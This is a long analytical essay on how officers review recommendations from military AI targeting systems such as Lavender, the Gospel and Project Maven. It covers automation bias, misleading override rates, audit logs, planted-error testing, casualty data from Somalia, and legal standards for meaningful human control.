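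Accountability should encourage care, because someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to check it. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers who can blame a machine when things go wrong will try less hard to prevent it. This worry is based on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments. Accountability could also encourage officers to agree with the machine. If an officer rejects a recommendation and a missile launcher escapes, she has to explain why she overruled the software.

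Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Another team had reduced overreliance this way in a task of planning healthy meals. This would be harder with targets that software has found, because the officer has nothing to deliberate about until the recommendation arrives. A January 2026 article in War on the Rocks distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees the alternatives and discounts them, from workflows that narrow her options before she knows there was a choice. The participants in these experiments at least saw the aircraft or the image themselves.

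### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about how Israeli officers handled machine recommendations in Gaza comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His November 2023 article *‘A mass assassination factory’* relied on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence to describe the Gospel, a system that could generate targets almost automatically and far faster than people had before. It allowed the army to strike the homes of suspected Hamas members, even junior ones, on a massive scale.

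The same sources said that target files included an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill, and that commanders had raised the number they would accept. By the military's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that included residential towers and public buildings. Software may have helped to find targets for that category, but people created the category and decided to bomb the targets in it.

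Lavender assessed individuals, as Abraham described in *‘Lavender’* (2024). According to Fortune's summary (2024), the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of its criteria they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list included as many as 37,000 people. The system's data included some civil defence workers, so it could plausibly have misclassified rescue workers as fighters. Fortune noted that the sources were anonymous and that it couldn't verify their account.

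The officers also said that Lavender was about 90% accurate. According to Ynetnews, an intelligence unit got the figure by checking a random sample, and the army then approved the system for extensive use. If the figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked in error. The true number could be higher or lower, because the error rate would depend on the army's cutoff score and on whom the checkers counted as a militant.

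Early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the intelligence behind them, according to the extract published by Longreads (2024). One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. Another, identified as B., told +972 that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds", as quoted by Common Dreams.

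Checking that the target was a man would reveal the error if the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not if it had marked a male rescue worker or a man who had borrowed a militant's phone. Officers could have done this check perfectly and still missed most of the errors that mattered.

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. She would review 180 names an hour, and at the reported accuracy about 18 of them would be wrong. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 20-second figure comes from one source and nobody has shown that officers reviewed all 37,000 people at that speed.

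By the same arithmetic, a longer check was feasible. Ten minutes per person would have taken about 6,170 hours, which 30 officers could also have finished in 26 days. Thirty officers is not many for an army at war, so the length of the list doesn't by itself explain a 20-second review.

### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejected much of this account. In a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts who is one. It described information systems as "merely tools for analysts" and said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. UPI (2024) reported that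 a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the system a few days later.

The sources and the military directly contradict each other about what Lavender did. A system that scores people by their likeness to militants is making a prediction, even if its owners call it something else, so one of the two accounts must be wrong. The military had been more forthcoming the previous November, when it acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a statement quoted in an article archived by the AI Incident Database.

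The military and the officers could both be telling the truth about review, because the military described what its directives required and the officers described what they and their colleagues did. An officer with a long queue might spend 20 seconds on each name even if the directives require an independent examination.

Defenders of the systems tend to rely on the formal rules too. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quotes the legal scholar Tal Mimran's view that the Gospel is a support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. It lists automation bias as a challenge and concedes that a rapid flow of suggestions can be seen as leaving no room for meaningful human judgement, but it answers that standard procedures require a series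 of checks. A commander's right to disregard a recommendation matters less if she lacks the time or information to use it.

Later assessments have not settled the matter. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully assess the reports without access to the systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

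If that is right, more of the responsibility falls on the commanders, though the checks are no better. Automation bias is a failing of individual judgement, but the officers in Abraham's account described something closer to a policy, with blanket approval for the lists, no duty to examine the basis for them and, according to Ynetnews, constant pressure to supply more targets. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms: senior officers are at fault if they write procedures telling staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves.

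This also helps to reconcile the findings of *Black Box Warfare* with what happened in Gaza. The Israeli personnel in the experiment could hesitate over a machine's recommendation without consequences. In October 2023, the same people might have approved it in 20 seconds because their commanders had told them that 20 seconds was enough.

### Mistakes without software

People chose wrong targets long before they had software to recommend targets. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites official American reviews of a 2019 strike at Baghuz, in Syria, and of the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. The reviewers found that the people responsible had worked from flawed or incomplete information and, in Kabul, had misinterpreted what they knew. According to Inkstick, New York Times journalists reviewed more than 1,300 Pentagon documents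 in 2021 and found that the military routinely failed to distinguish civilians from combatants and did not reliably learn from its errors. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study, lists weaknesses in how the US military investigated civilian casualties, including relying too much on inadequate video and letting units investigate themselves.

A fair judgement of a targeting system has to compare it with the tired analyst it assists, who also makes mistakes. Software can flag that a file's only source is eleven years old, the kind of problem Palantir's new consistency check is meant to catch. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, ideally, people who hand technical detail to software could spend more time on questions such as whether a strike is lawful. In an army that used the software this way, someone who refused to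 consider its output would put civilians at risk.

The comparison must also account for volume. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If, to use invented error rates, people alone got one target in five wrong and people with software got one in twenty wrong, the slower process would produce 20 mistaken targets a year and the faster one more than 900. An army doesn't have to strike everything on its list, and in the past it often held back, partly because it couldn't find or reach so many targets. Shereshevsky worries more that this restraint will disappear even where every recommendation is correct and every strike lawful. He leaves open whether, in a war as bitter as the one in Gaza, an army without such systems would have destroyed much less.

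## Whether the system's part can be separated from the human's

Investigators can ask whether an army without targeting software would have destroyed less of Gaza over the whole war. They can also ask what difference the software made to a single strike, and a case from Syria shows how hard that is to answer.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven's computer vision detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two farm labourers and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who said they had been driving home from an olive press.

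### Causal, cognitive and evidential separation

Whether the detection caused the attack depends on whether the attack would have happened without it. At Barisha the attack probably wouldn't have happened, because nobody else had noticed the vehicle, though a helicopter crew might have spotted it a minute later.

The cognitive question is whether the commander formed a view independently of the system. A detection only marks a vehicle, so somebody still had to judge that the people inside were a threat. What the commander looked at before making that judgement isn't public.

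For more than six years, no outsider could tell what the software had contributed, until Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven described its role. The military had rejected Barakat's claim, and it never released the results of a second review, which it opened after the broadcaster NPR investigated.

A clear answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An officer may approve a recommendation without reading it when pilots already had orders to hit the same building. In that case the software made no difference to whether the building was struck, and the officer exercised no judgement. Another officer may study a recommendation for two days and agree with it for good reasons of her own, although she would never have heard of the building without the software.

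The answer to the causal question also depends on how the question is worded. Suppose the warehouse from the earlier example was on an old target list and would have been struck on the fourth night of the war. Maven moved it up, and a missile hit it on the first morning, with forty workers inside. A spokesman could truthfully say that the warehouse would have been hit anyway, but the workers would not have been inside at night. An investigator would have to ask whether the same strike would have happened at the same hour and with the same weapon without Maven's recommendation.

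### Measuring how far advice moves a person

Psychologists who study advice ask people for an estimate, show them the advice, and ask again. Suppose an analyst looks at photographs of a site and puts the chance that it is military at 30%. The system gives 90%, and the analyst settles on 75%. The weight of advice is the distance she moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (75 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 45/60 = 0.75

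A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The weight is negative if she moved away from the advice. If the system's figure matches her first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even though the agreement may have led her to stop looking.

A high weight doesn't mean the recommendation decided the outcome. Suppose the commander strikes only sites that her analysts think are at least 80% likely to be military. The analyst above moves three-quarters of the way towards the system's figure, but the site stays off the list. Another analyst starts at 78%, sees a system estimate of 98% and settles on 80%. The site goes on the list, although her weight is only 0.1.

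The formula also attributes any change between the two estimates to the system, whatever caused it. If the analyst pulled newer photographs after reading the recommendation and saw missile canisters in the yard, the canisters may explain most of her move from 30% to 75%. Researchers can allow for this by having a comparison group make a second estimate without advice.

A commander's approval of a target records neither the system's advice nor the commander's estimate before seeing that advice, so nobody can use the approval to calculate how much weight the commander gave the advice.

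### Why override rates mislead

An army that wants to show that its officers check the software's recommendations might publish how often they override them. A rate near zero would look like rubber-stamping, and 10% would look like scrutiny.

Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewer A reads the files and rejects 80 of the wrong recommendations and 20 sound ones. Reviewer B has stopped reading the files and rejects one in ten recommendations at random, on average 10 wrong and 90 sound.

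| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 20 | 90 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 2.2% | 10% |

Reviewer B's list is shorter than the system's but just as inaccurate. Changes in the override rate over time are no easier to interpret. If the rate falls from 10% to 2% in a year, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have got tired.

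To tell A from B, somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong, and an army knows this only in part. It seldom has a reason to find out what a rejected building really was. After a strike, staff assess whether the weapon destroyed its target, but that doesn't establish whether the building was what the file described.

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, Military Times reported. The department's inspector general gave reason for concern in May, finding that funding for a platform for managing civilian harm data had ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

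### What a log would need to contain

Better records would answer some of these questions. For the warehouse, an investigator would want at least:

- the version of each model involved, because an update can change what the software flags from one day to the next
- the inputs, meaning the images, database entries and reports that the model drew on, with their dates (the twelve-year-old label would turn up here)
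- the output and its confidence score, exactly as the software produced them at the time
- what appeared on the officer's screen, since a score of 55% may have reached her as a plain yellow box
- how long she had the file open, and what else she opened
- any edits, such as a corrected label or a changed rank
- her reasons for accepting or refusing, written at the time

The log would have to cover refused recommendations as well as accepted ones. Otherwise nobody could work out even the override rate.

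Some of these entries are easier to fake than others. A file can stay open while the officer answers the phone, and officers who know they are being timed will learn to leave files open. Written reasons tend to become a stock sentence that officers paste in. Even so, a viewing time of 20 seconds would be strong evidence that an officer had not read a forty-page folder. The 20-second figure for Lavender rests on one officer's recollection, and a log could have confirmed or refuted it.

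The technology for this exists. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out what to log at each stage of a model's life and why, and proposes a storage design that makes tampering evident. A common way to do this is to give each entry a code calculated from the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The paper includes a small software library that logs common development work with modest overhead. Logging a targeting network with more than a hundred data sources would be a much bigger job, but Maven already has to gather most of this information to display it.

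### What Maven is known to record

The US military hasn't said publicly which of these things Maven keeps, but there is some indirect evidence. A Georgetown study quoted in The Stack's *Palantir boasts of military AI target detection wins as growth surges* describes Maven as carrying strike requests up the chain of command for approval and possibly storing damage assessments. According to CSIS, analysts confirm or correct the software's labels in the same interface. If the label, the correction and the approval all go through one system, that system holds at least a brief record of each.

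Palantir advertises more extensive record-keeping, promising auditing and "historical lineage" in its AI Platform, the layer through which Maven uses language models. Alex Karp, the company's chief executive, praised "functional audit logs" in a February 2026 letter to shareholders, quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*. He was writing about protecting citizens from government snooping, but if a log can show that an official read a file they shouldn't have, it could also show which target files an officer read.

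The company that makes the language model would probably not have a copy of its output. According to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, outside providers that host models for the platform do not retain customers' prompts or the models' answers. If the same terms apply on classified networks and an officer had Claude summarise a target folder, the only record of that summary would be on the military's side.

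This all describes a product Palantir sells to many customers. It is good evidence that the military could log the system's recommendations, but it doesn't show whether anyone switched the logging on, how long the entries last, or whether staff can match an entry to a particular strike. Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had contributed to a deadly 2024 strike in Iraq, which suggests that the logging was off, the entries weren't kept long enough, or staff couldn't match them to the strike.

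Investigators may also never have checked what part the system played, even if a complete log exists. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes the group's review of hundreds of US military assessments of civilian harm. The assessments were mainly meant to determine whether civilians had been harmed, and they did not cover the technology used to choose the target.

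The Israeli military's 2024 statement about Lavender has a similar gap. It sets out what analysts must examine but doesn't mention keeping a record of how they examined it.

### The label on machine-made intelligence

Freedberg (2025), in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, reported that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had started putting a standard border around every AI-generated product, with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the border shows that the product "has not been touched by human hands". He wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this when they looked at such a product. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency was the first in the US intelligence community to use such a label routinely.

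This is an improvement for the person reading the product, who can decide to examine it more closely, but it helps an investigator less. The published wording doesn't identify the model or give its confidence. It also covers only the easy case, in which no person was involved. Once an analyst has corrected one box in an image and passed it on, the wording no longer applies, even though the software produced nearly all of the result.

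The label might also get lost on the way to the commander. Suppose an analyst reads a labelled product about the harbour and types "three launchers seen in yard" into the target folder. To the commander, this looks like the analyst's own observation. To prevent this, the software would have to attach the label to the claim about the launchers as well as to the picture, and keep it in every summary that repeats the claim.

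### What a complete log would still leave out

An investigator with a full log might rerun the model to see why it flagged the warehouse and get a different answer. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce two different summaries. The live feeds will also have changed, and the developer may have replaced the model. At the September hearing Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, said that statistical systems can give very different outputs after small changes in their inputs, and that the more complex ones are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

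This is a reason to store the original output instead of relying on regenerating it. The investigator could learn from the stored output what the officer saw, which matters most for judging the officer, but not why the model ranked the warehouse ninth instead of nine-hundredth.

She can't rerun the officer's decision without the recommendation, and no log shows what the officer would have decided. The best she can do is look at similar cases, such as what the same staff did with comparable sites that Maven hadn't flagged.

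Because Maven puts so many sources on one map, a reviewer who wants to check one of its recommendations will usually do so by looking at other things in Maven. The software may therefore have helped form her entire view of the site, which makes it harder to separate her judgment from the software's influence.

This can make a dependent reviewer look independent. Suppose the analyst who would have said 30% from the raw photographs first sees the site with Maven's boxes already drawn on it. She records a first estimate of 80%. The system then gives its formal figure of 90%, and she settles on 82%. Her weight of advice is 2/10, or 0.2, so she appears to have relied little on the system. The weight is 52/60, or about 0.87, when measured from the 30% she would have given without the boxes.

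A log of what she opened would help, because raw drone video is better independent evidence than a second map layer built from the same detections. But it would help only if she could interpret the video correctly.

A detailed record of what people believed before a strike doesn't make the belief more accurate. On 1 April 2018, a US task force in Somalia attacked a pickup truck and killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes how Americans watching live video had noted each time an "adult male" got in or out of the truck. The notes were detailed enough to reconstruct what the watchers believed, but the watchers had mistaken the woman and the child for one man. The Pentagon's inquiry acknowledged the two deaths and found that the task force had followed standard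 procedures.

### Blind first judgements and planted errors

Testing the reviewers can supply some of the information missing from logs. In one test, suggested by Holbrook and colleagues, people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer. This provides the first estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first protected their independence, but it also led them to keep some of their own mistakes. An army that adopted this method would have to watch for both effects.

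When the software found the target, asking an analyst to check the building tells her that the software recommended it. An army could avoid this by giving her coordinates and recent unlabelled pictures of 100 sites, 50 from Maven's list and 50 ordinary buildings from the same towns, and asking her what each one is. If she identifies a site on Maven's list as an ordinary warehouse, staff know that the recommendation needs another look. This is too slow for a launcher that has just left a tunnel, but staff could do it for a sample of the fixed targets they list before a war.

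The other method is to plant errors. Airports routinely do this with a technique called threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the machine displays a message that the threat was artificial. If she lets the bag through, it shows her what she missed. Supervisors can then see what share of the planted threats each screener catches.

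Staff could tell the two reviewers in the override example apart by planting errors. Suppose they add 50 false recommendations to each reviewer's queue, such as a clinic labeled as a command post. Reviewer A should catch about 40 and reviewer B about 5. With a sample this small, A's true rate could be anywhere from roughly 67% to 89%, but that is still far above B's. Staff wouldn't need to know the truth about any real target, because they made the false recommendations themselves.

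In a similar experiment, described in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested readings that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Because these were trained people doing their own job with the image in front of them, the result is a stronger warning for targeting than the experiments with civilians and drone pictures.

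Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and two colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A targeting system's errors also become rarer as it improves, but planting errors regularly would make them more common among the recommendations reviewers see.

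A planted target could get through and be bombed, so staff would need a hard stop that removes every plant before the list reaches anyone who can order a strike. Some commanders will reasonably refuse to run that risk during a war. They could still test their staff in exercises, although Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who testified at the September hearing, argued that tests should include realistic time pressure. Plants can also be too easy to spot. An analyst who notices a clinic under a false label may still miss an outdated file on a school that was walled off from a naval base years ago.

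Even a well-run test shows only how often an officer catches planted errors. It is reasonable to presume that an officer who catches 80% of them was paying attention on the morning in question, and that one who catches 10% was not, but neither rate proves what the officer did with a particular file.

### What totals can show: the Airwars study of Somalia

Outsiders don't have logs or test results, so some have turned to casualty totals. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's study of Somalia, where the military introduced Maven at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Engineers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

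Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi used its data to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the results. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

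The increase in strikes accounts for most of the additional civilian deaths. At the pre-Maven rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a rise of about a third in deaths per strike, to 0.52.

The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap that wide would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had stayed the same.

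The rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that in March 2017 the US decided to treat parts of Somalia as an area of active hostilities. Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more. Looser rules alone would be expected to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, which is the pattern in the data.

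The dates make this worse because the rules were loosened about nine months before Maven arrived, and the "before" period includes those months under the new rules. It would be better to compare those nine months with the two years that followed, since the looser rules applied throughout and only the later period had Maven. But that comparison would include even fewer strikes.

The counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the CIA neither confirms nor denies its attacks there, and that it has become harder to tell whose aircraft carried out a given strike. In February 2020 Airwars put the minimum number of civilians killed since 2007 at 71, while the US military's Africa Command admitted to two. The new study's minimum for just four of those years is 104, so Airwars has presumably added or reclassified cases since. A careful monitor should make such revisions when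 new evidence comes in, but they mean the totals partly reflect how much research people have done on each period.

Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The study compares a period when the software was available with one when it wasn't. Staff may have used it for most of the 153 strikes or for very few. The first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and analysts may often have ignored them.

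Shabibi acknowledges most of this, and writes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". His main conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is modest and sound. It matters because Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The title of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that the AI caused the deaths, which the data can't support. Even a firm result about the models of 2017 would be of little use in judging the ones the military used over Iran.

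One purpose of Maven is to find more targets faster, so it may have made some of the extra 89 strikes possible. If it did, the deaths in those strikes are part of its effect, even if each strike was as careful as before, and a comparison of deaths per strike would miss them. But the rule changes could also explain all 89, and the totals can't show how many strikes were due to Maven and how many to the rule changes.

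Such studies would be far more informative if the military published, for each strike, whether a system had recommended the target, without naming the target or the system. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without a recommendation in the same months and under the same rules. A witness at the September hearing proposed adding such information to the Pentagon's annual casualty reports.

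Anyone comparing strikes made with and without Maven would have to compare strikes on similar targets in similar conditions. Staff may use Maven more for moving vehicles than for old bunkers, and vehicles are riskier to strike. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an analysis of 884 operations in Airwars' data that linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and found the most casualties in night attacks. If officers relied on Maven more at night, the system would look more dangerous than it is.

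American forces carried out 144 strikes in Somalia in the first year of President Trump's second term, according to Oladipo, but Africa Command has stopped giving reporters its casualty estimates while it finalises a policy that it calls temporary.

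## What human control over a lethal decision requires

A log might show that an officer had a target file open for four minutes before she approved the strike. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about what she had to do in that time, and therefore about whether four minutes was enough. They wrote most of their standards for autonomous weapons, so a standard may describe her situation well without legally applying to it.

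### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. Writing for the group in 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two premises they expected most people to accept: that a machine shouldn't apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. Campaigners have mostly concentrated on machines that act alone, but an officer using Maven is much closer to the person pressing the button.

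In a November 2013 memorandum to diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, Article 36 listed three requirements for human control over an attack. The people who plan and launch the attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and the reason for suggesting that particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

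The officer would need to know the specific reason for a recommendation. In the case of the warehouse by the harbour, she would need to know that the software suggested it because of a database entry from twelve years ago. A list of names and coordinates would not meet this standard, even if she studied it for hours. An investigator would need to know what appeared on her screen to find out whether the army had met the standard.

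Campaigners also wanted control over each attack. In 2016, Common Dreams quoted Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch as saying that control over "overall operations" was not enough. American doctrine allows a commander to approve several hundred targets as one list, but she would then have trouble showing that she controlled each strike.

"Meaningful" can mean almost anything, and two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, tried to pin it down in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will in which people control an action when the process behind it is their own and responds to reasons. Their account has two conditions:

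- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** for any outcome, there is at least one person in the system's design or use who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible.

The army has a reason to strike the warehouse if it holds missiles and a reason not to if it holds rice. If the old entry would have put the building on the list in either case, the process failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to those reasons. This treats the staff and the database as part of the system, along with the software. The process may have failed even if the officer read the folder for an hour. Software that reliably detected the change of use could satisfy the condition while she paid no attention, which is an odd result for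 a theory of human control.

The tracing condition partly fixes this, because it requires one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for the strike. It is not met if only an engineer knows how often the model mislabels trucks and only the commander knows that she will answer for the strike. An army could meet it by telling commanders the error rates of the software they use. An investigator could check this by looking for training records and the test results the commander received.

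These conditions make the standard easier to test, but no process responds to every relevant fact, so an army still has to decide how many mistakes are compatible with control.

States have not made meaningful human control binding law. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, reports that more than 70 states supported a binding standard at talks in Geneva in March 2026. The standard would require either meaningful human control or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". DiNapoli, a serving major in the US military, argues in the law-journal article *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Defense Department should adopt meaningful human control.

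The talks in March concerned weapons, but campaigners now want human control over decision support as well. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for separate UN discussions in June, extends this concern to decisions about whom to target and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment," dates from 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, but the phrase still lacks a clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

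The US government left the phrase open on purpose. Its delegates in Geneva argue that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the mission, and can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The Lieber Institute article compares a system that shoots down incoming drones with a loitering munition that circles over a city until it finds a target. The air-defence system may need less human input at the moment of firing. This is a good reason not to set one time limit for every weapon, but a weaker reason to have no test at all, since the Pentagon could write one test for air defence and another for cities.

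At the March talks, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An officer who sincerely believes that the yellow box marks a launcher is acting in good faith, even if it marks a water tanker and she has no way of catching the error. "Care" demands more of her, but how much more would again depend on the context.

The directive covers only weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House draft of the annual defence bill would extend it to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, called that a "big change", which implies that the directive does not already cover such systems.

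A looser rule covers decision support. Lyngaas reported that Pentagon guidelines from 2020 use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" for the use of AI in general, but these are broad principles without the procedures that the directive sets for weapons.

The Pentagon can use legal reviews and tests under realistic conditions to show that a weapon complies with the directive. These show that the weapon allows a person to exercise judgment, but they can't show that anyone did so before a particular strike. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates an officer approved has probably met the standard, whether she spent a week on the coordinates or copied them from the top of a list.

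The directive is also only policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that no federal law clearly prevents AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control. A bipartisan House bill would make human oversight a legal requirement, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

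### The rewrite of the directive

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* reported that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. That seems to have been wrong, or at least premature. In May, a Pentagon official cited the directive containing that requirement to CNN as current policy, and Lyngaas reported that it was still in effect.

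Senior officials wanted to change the directive. On 19 May Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He mentioned lessons from Iran, but his examples were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile after launch. These systems may have to act before a person can, and they have little to do with software that ranks buildings for a commander.

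President Trump ordered the rewrite of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires a review every year after that. The new version must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

The memorandum never uses the word "judgment", but it requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can watch what a system does, see the results and correct it when necessary. Targeting software could meet that definition even if staff discovered and corrected a fault only after it had misidentified a building and a strike had killed the people inside. One wouldn't expect a presidential order to contain detailed rules on target review, so the omission of "judgment" is only weak evidence of what the new directive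 will contain.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by the deadline. Military Times, reporting on a congressional hearing later in September, still treated the 2023 text as the rule. The Pentagon could have finished a draft without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so the public may never see all the rules.

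According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine says that future warfare "may require" completely autonomous systems, and that relying exclusively on AI calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines". The doctrine doesn't provide those guidelines, but the new directive could.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not civilian or specially protected. The duty therefore applies to the staff who prepare a strike as well as the commander who approves it, whether the target came from software, an informant or an old map.

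The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 57 doesn't bind it as treaty law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined the protocol. The US government accepts a duty that is narrower in form, to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Since a 2023 revision, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has discussed verifying targets as one of those precautions. The revised manual also tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

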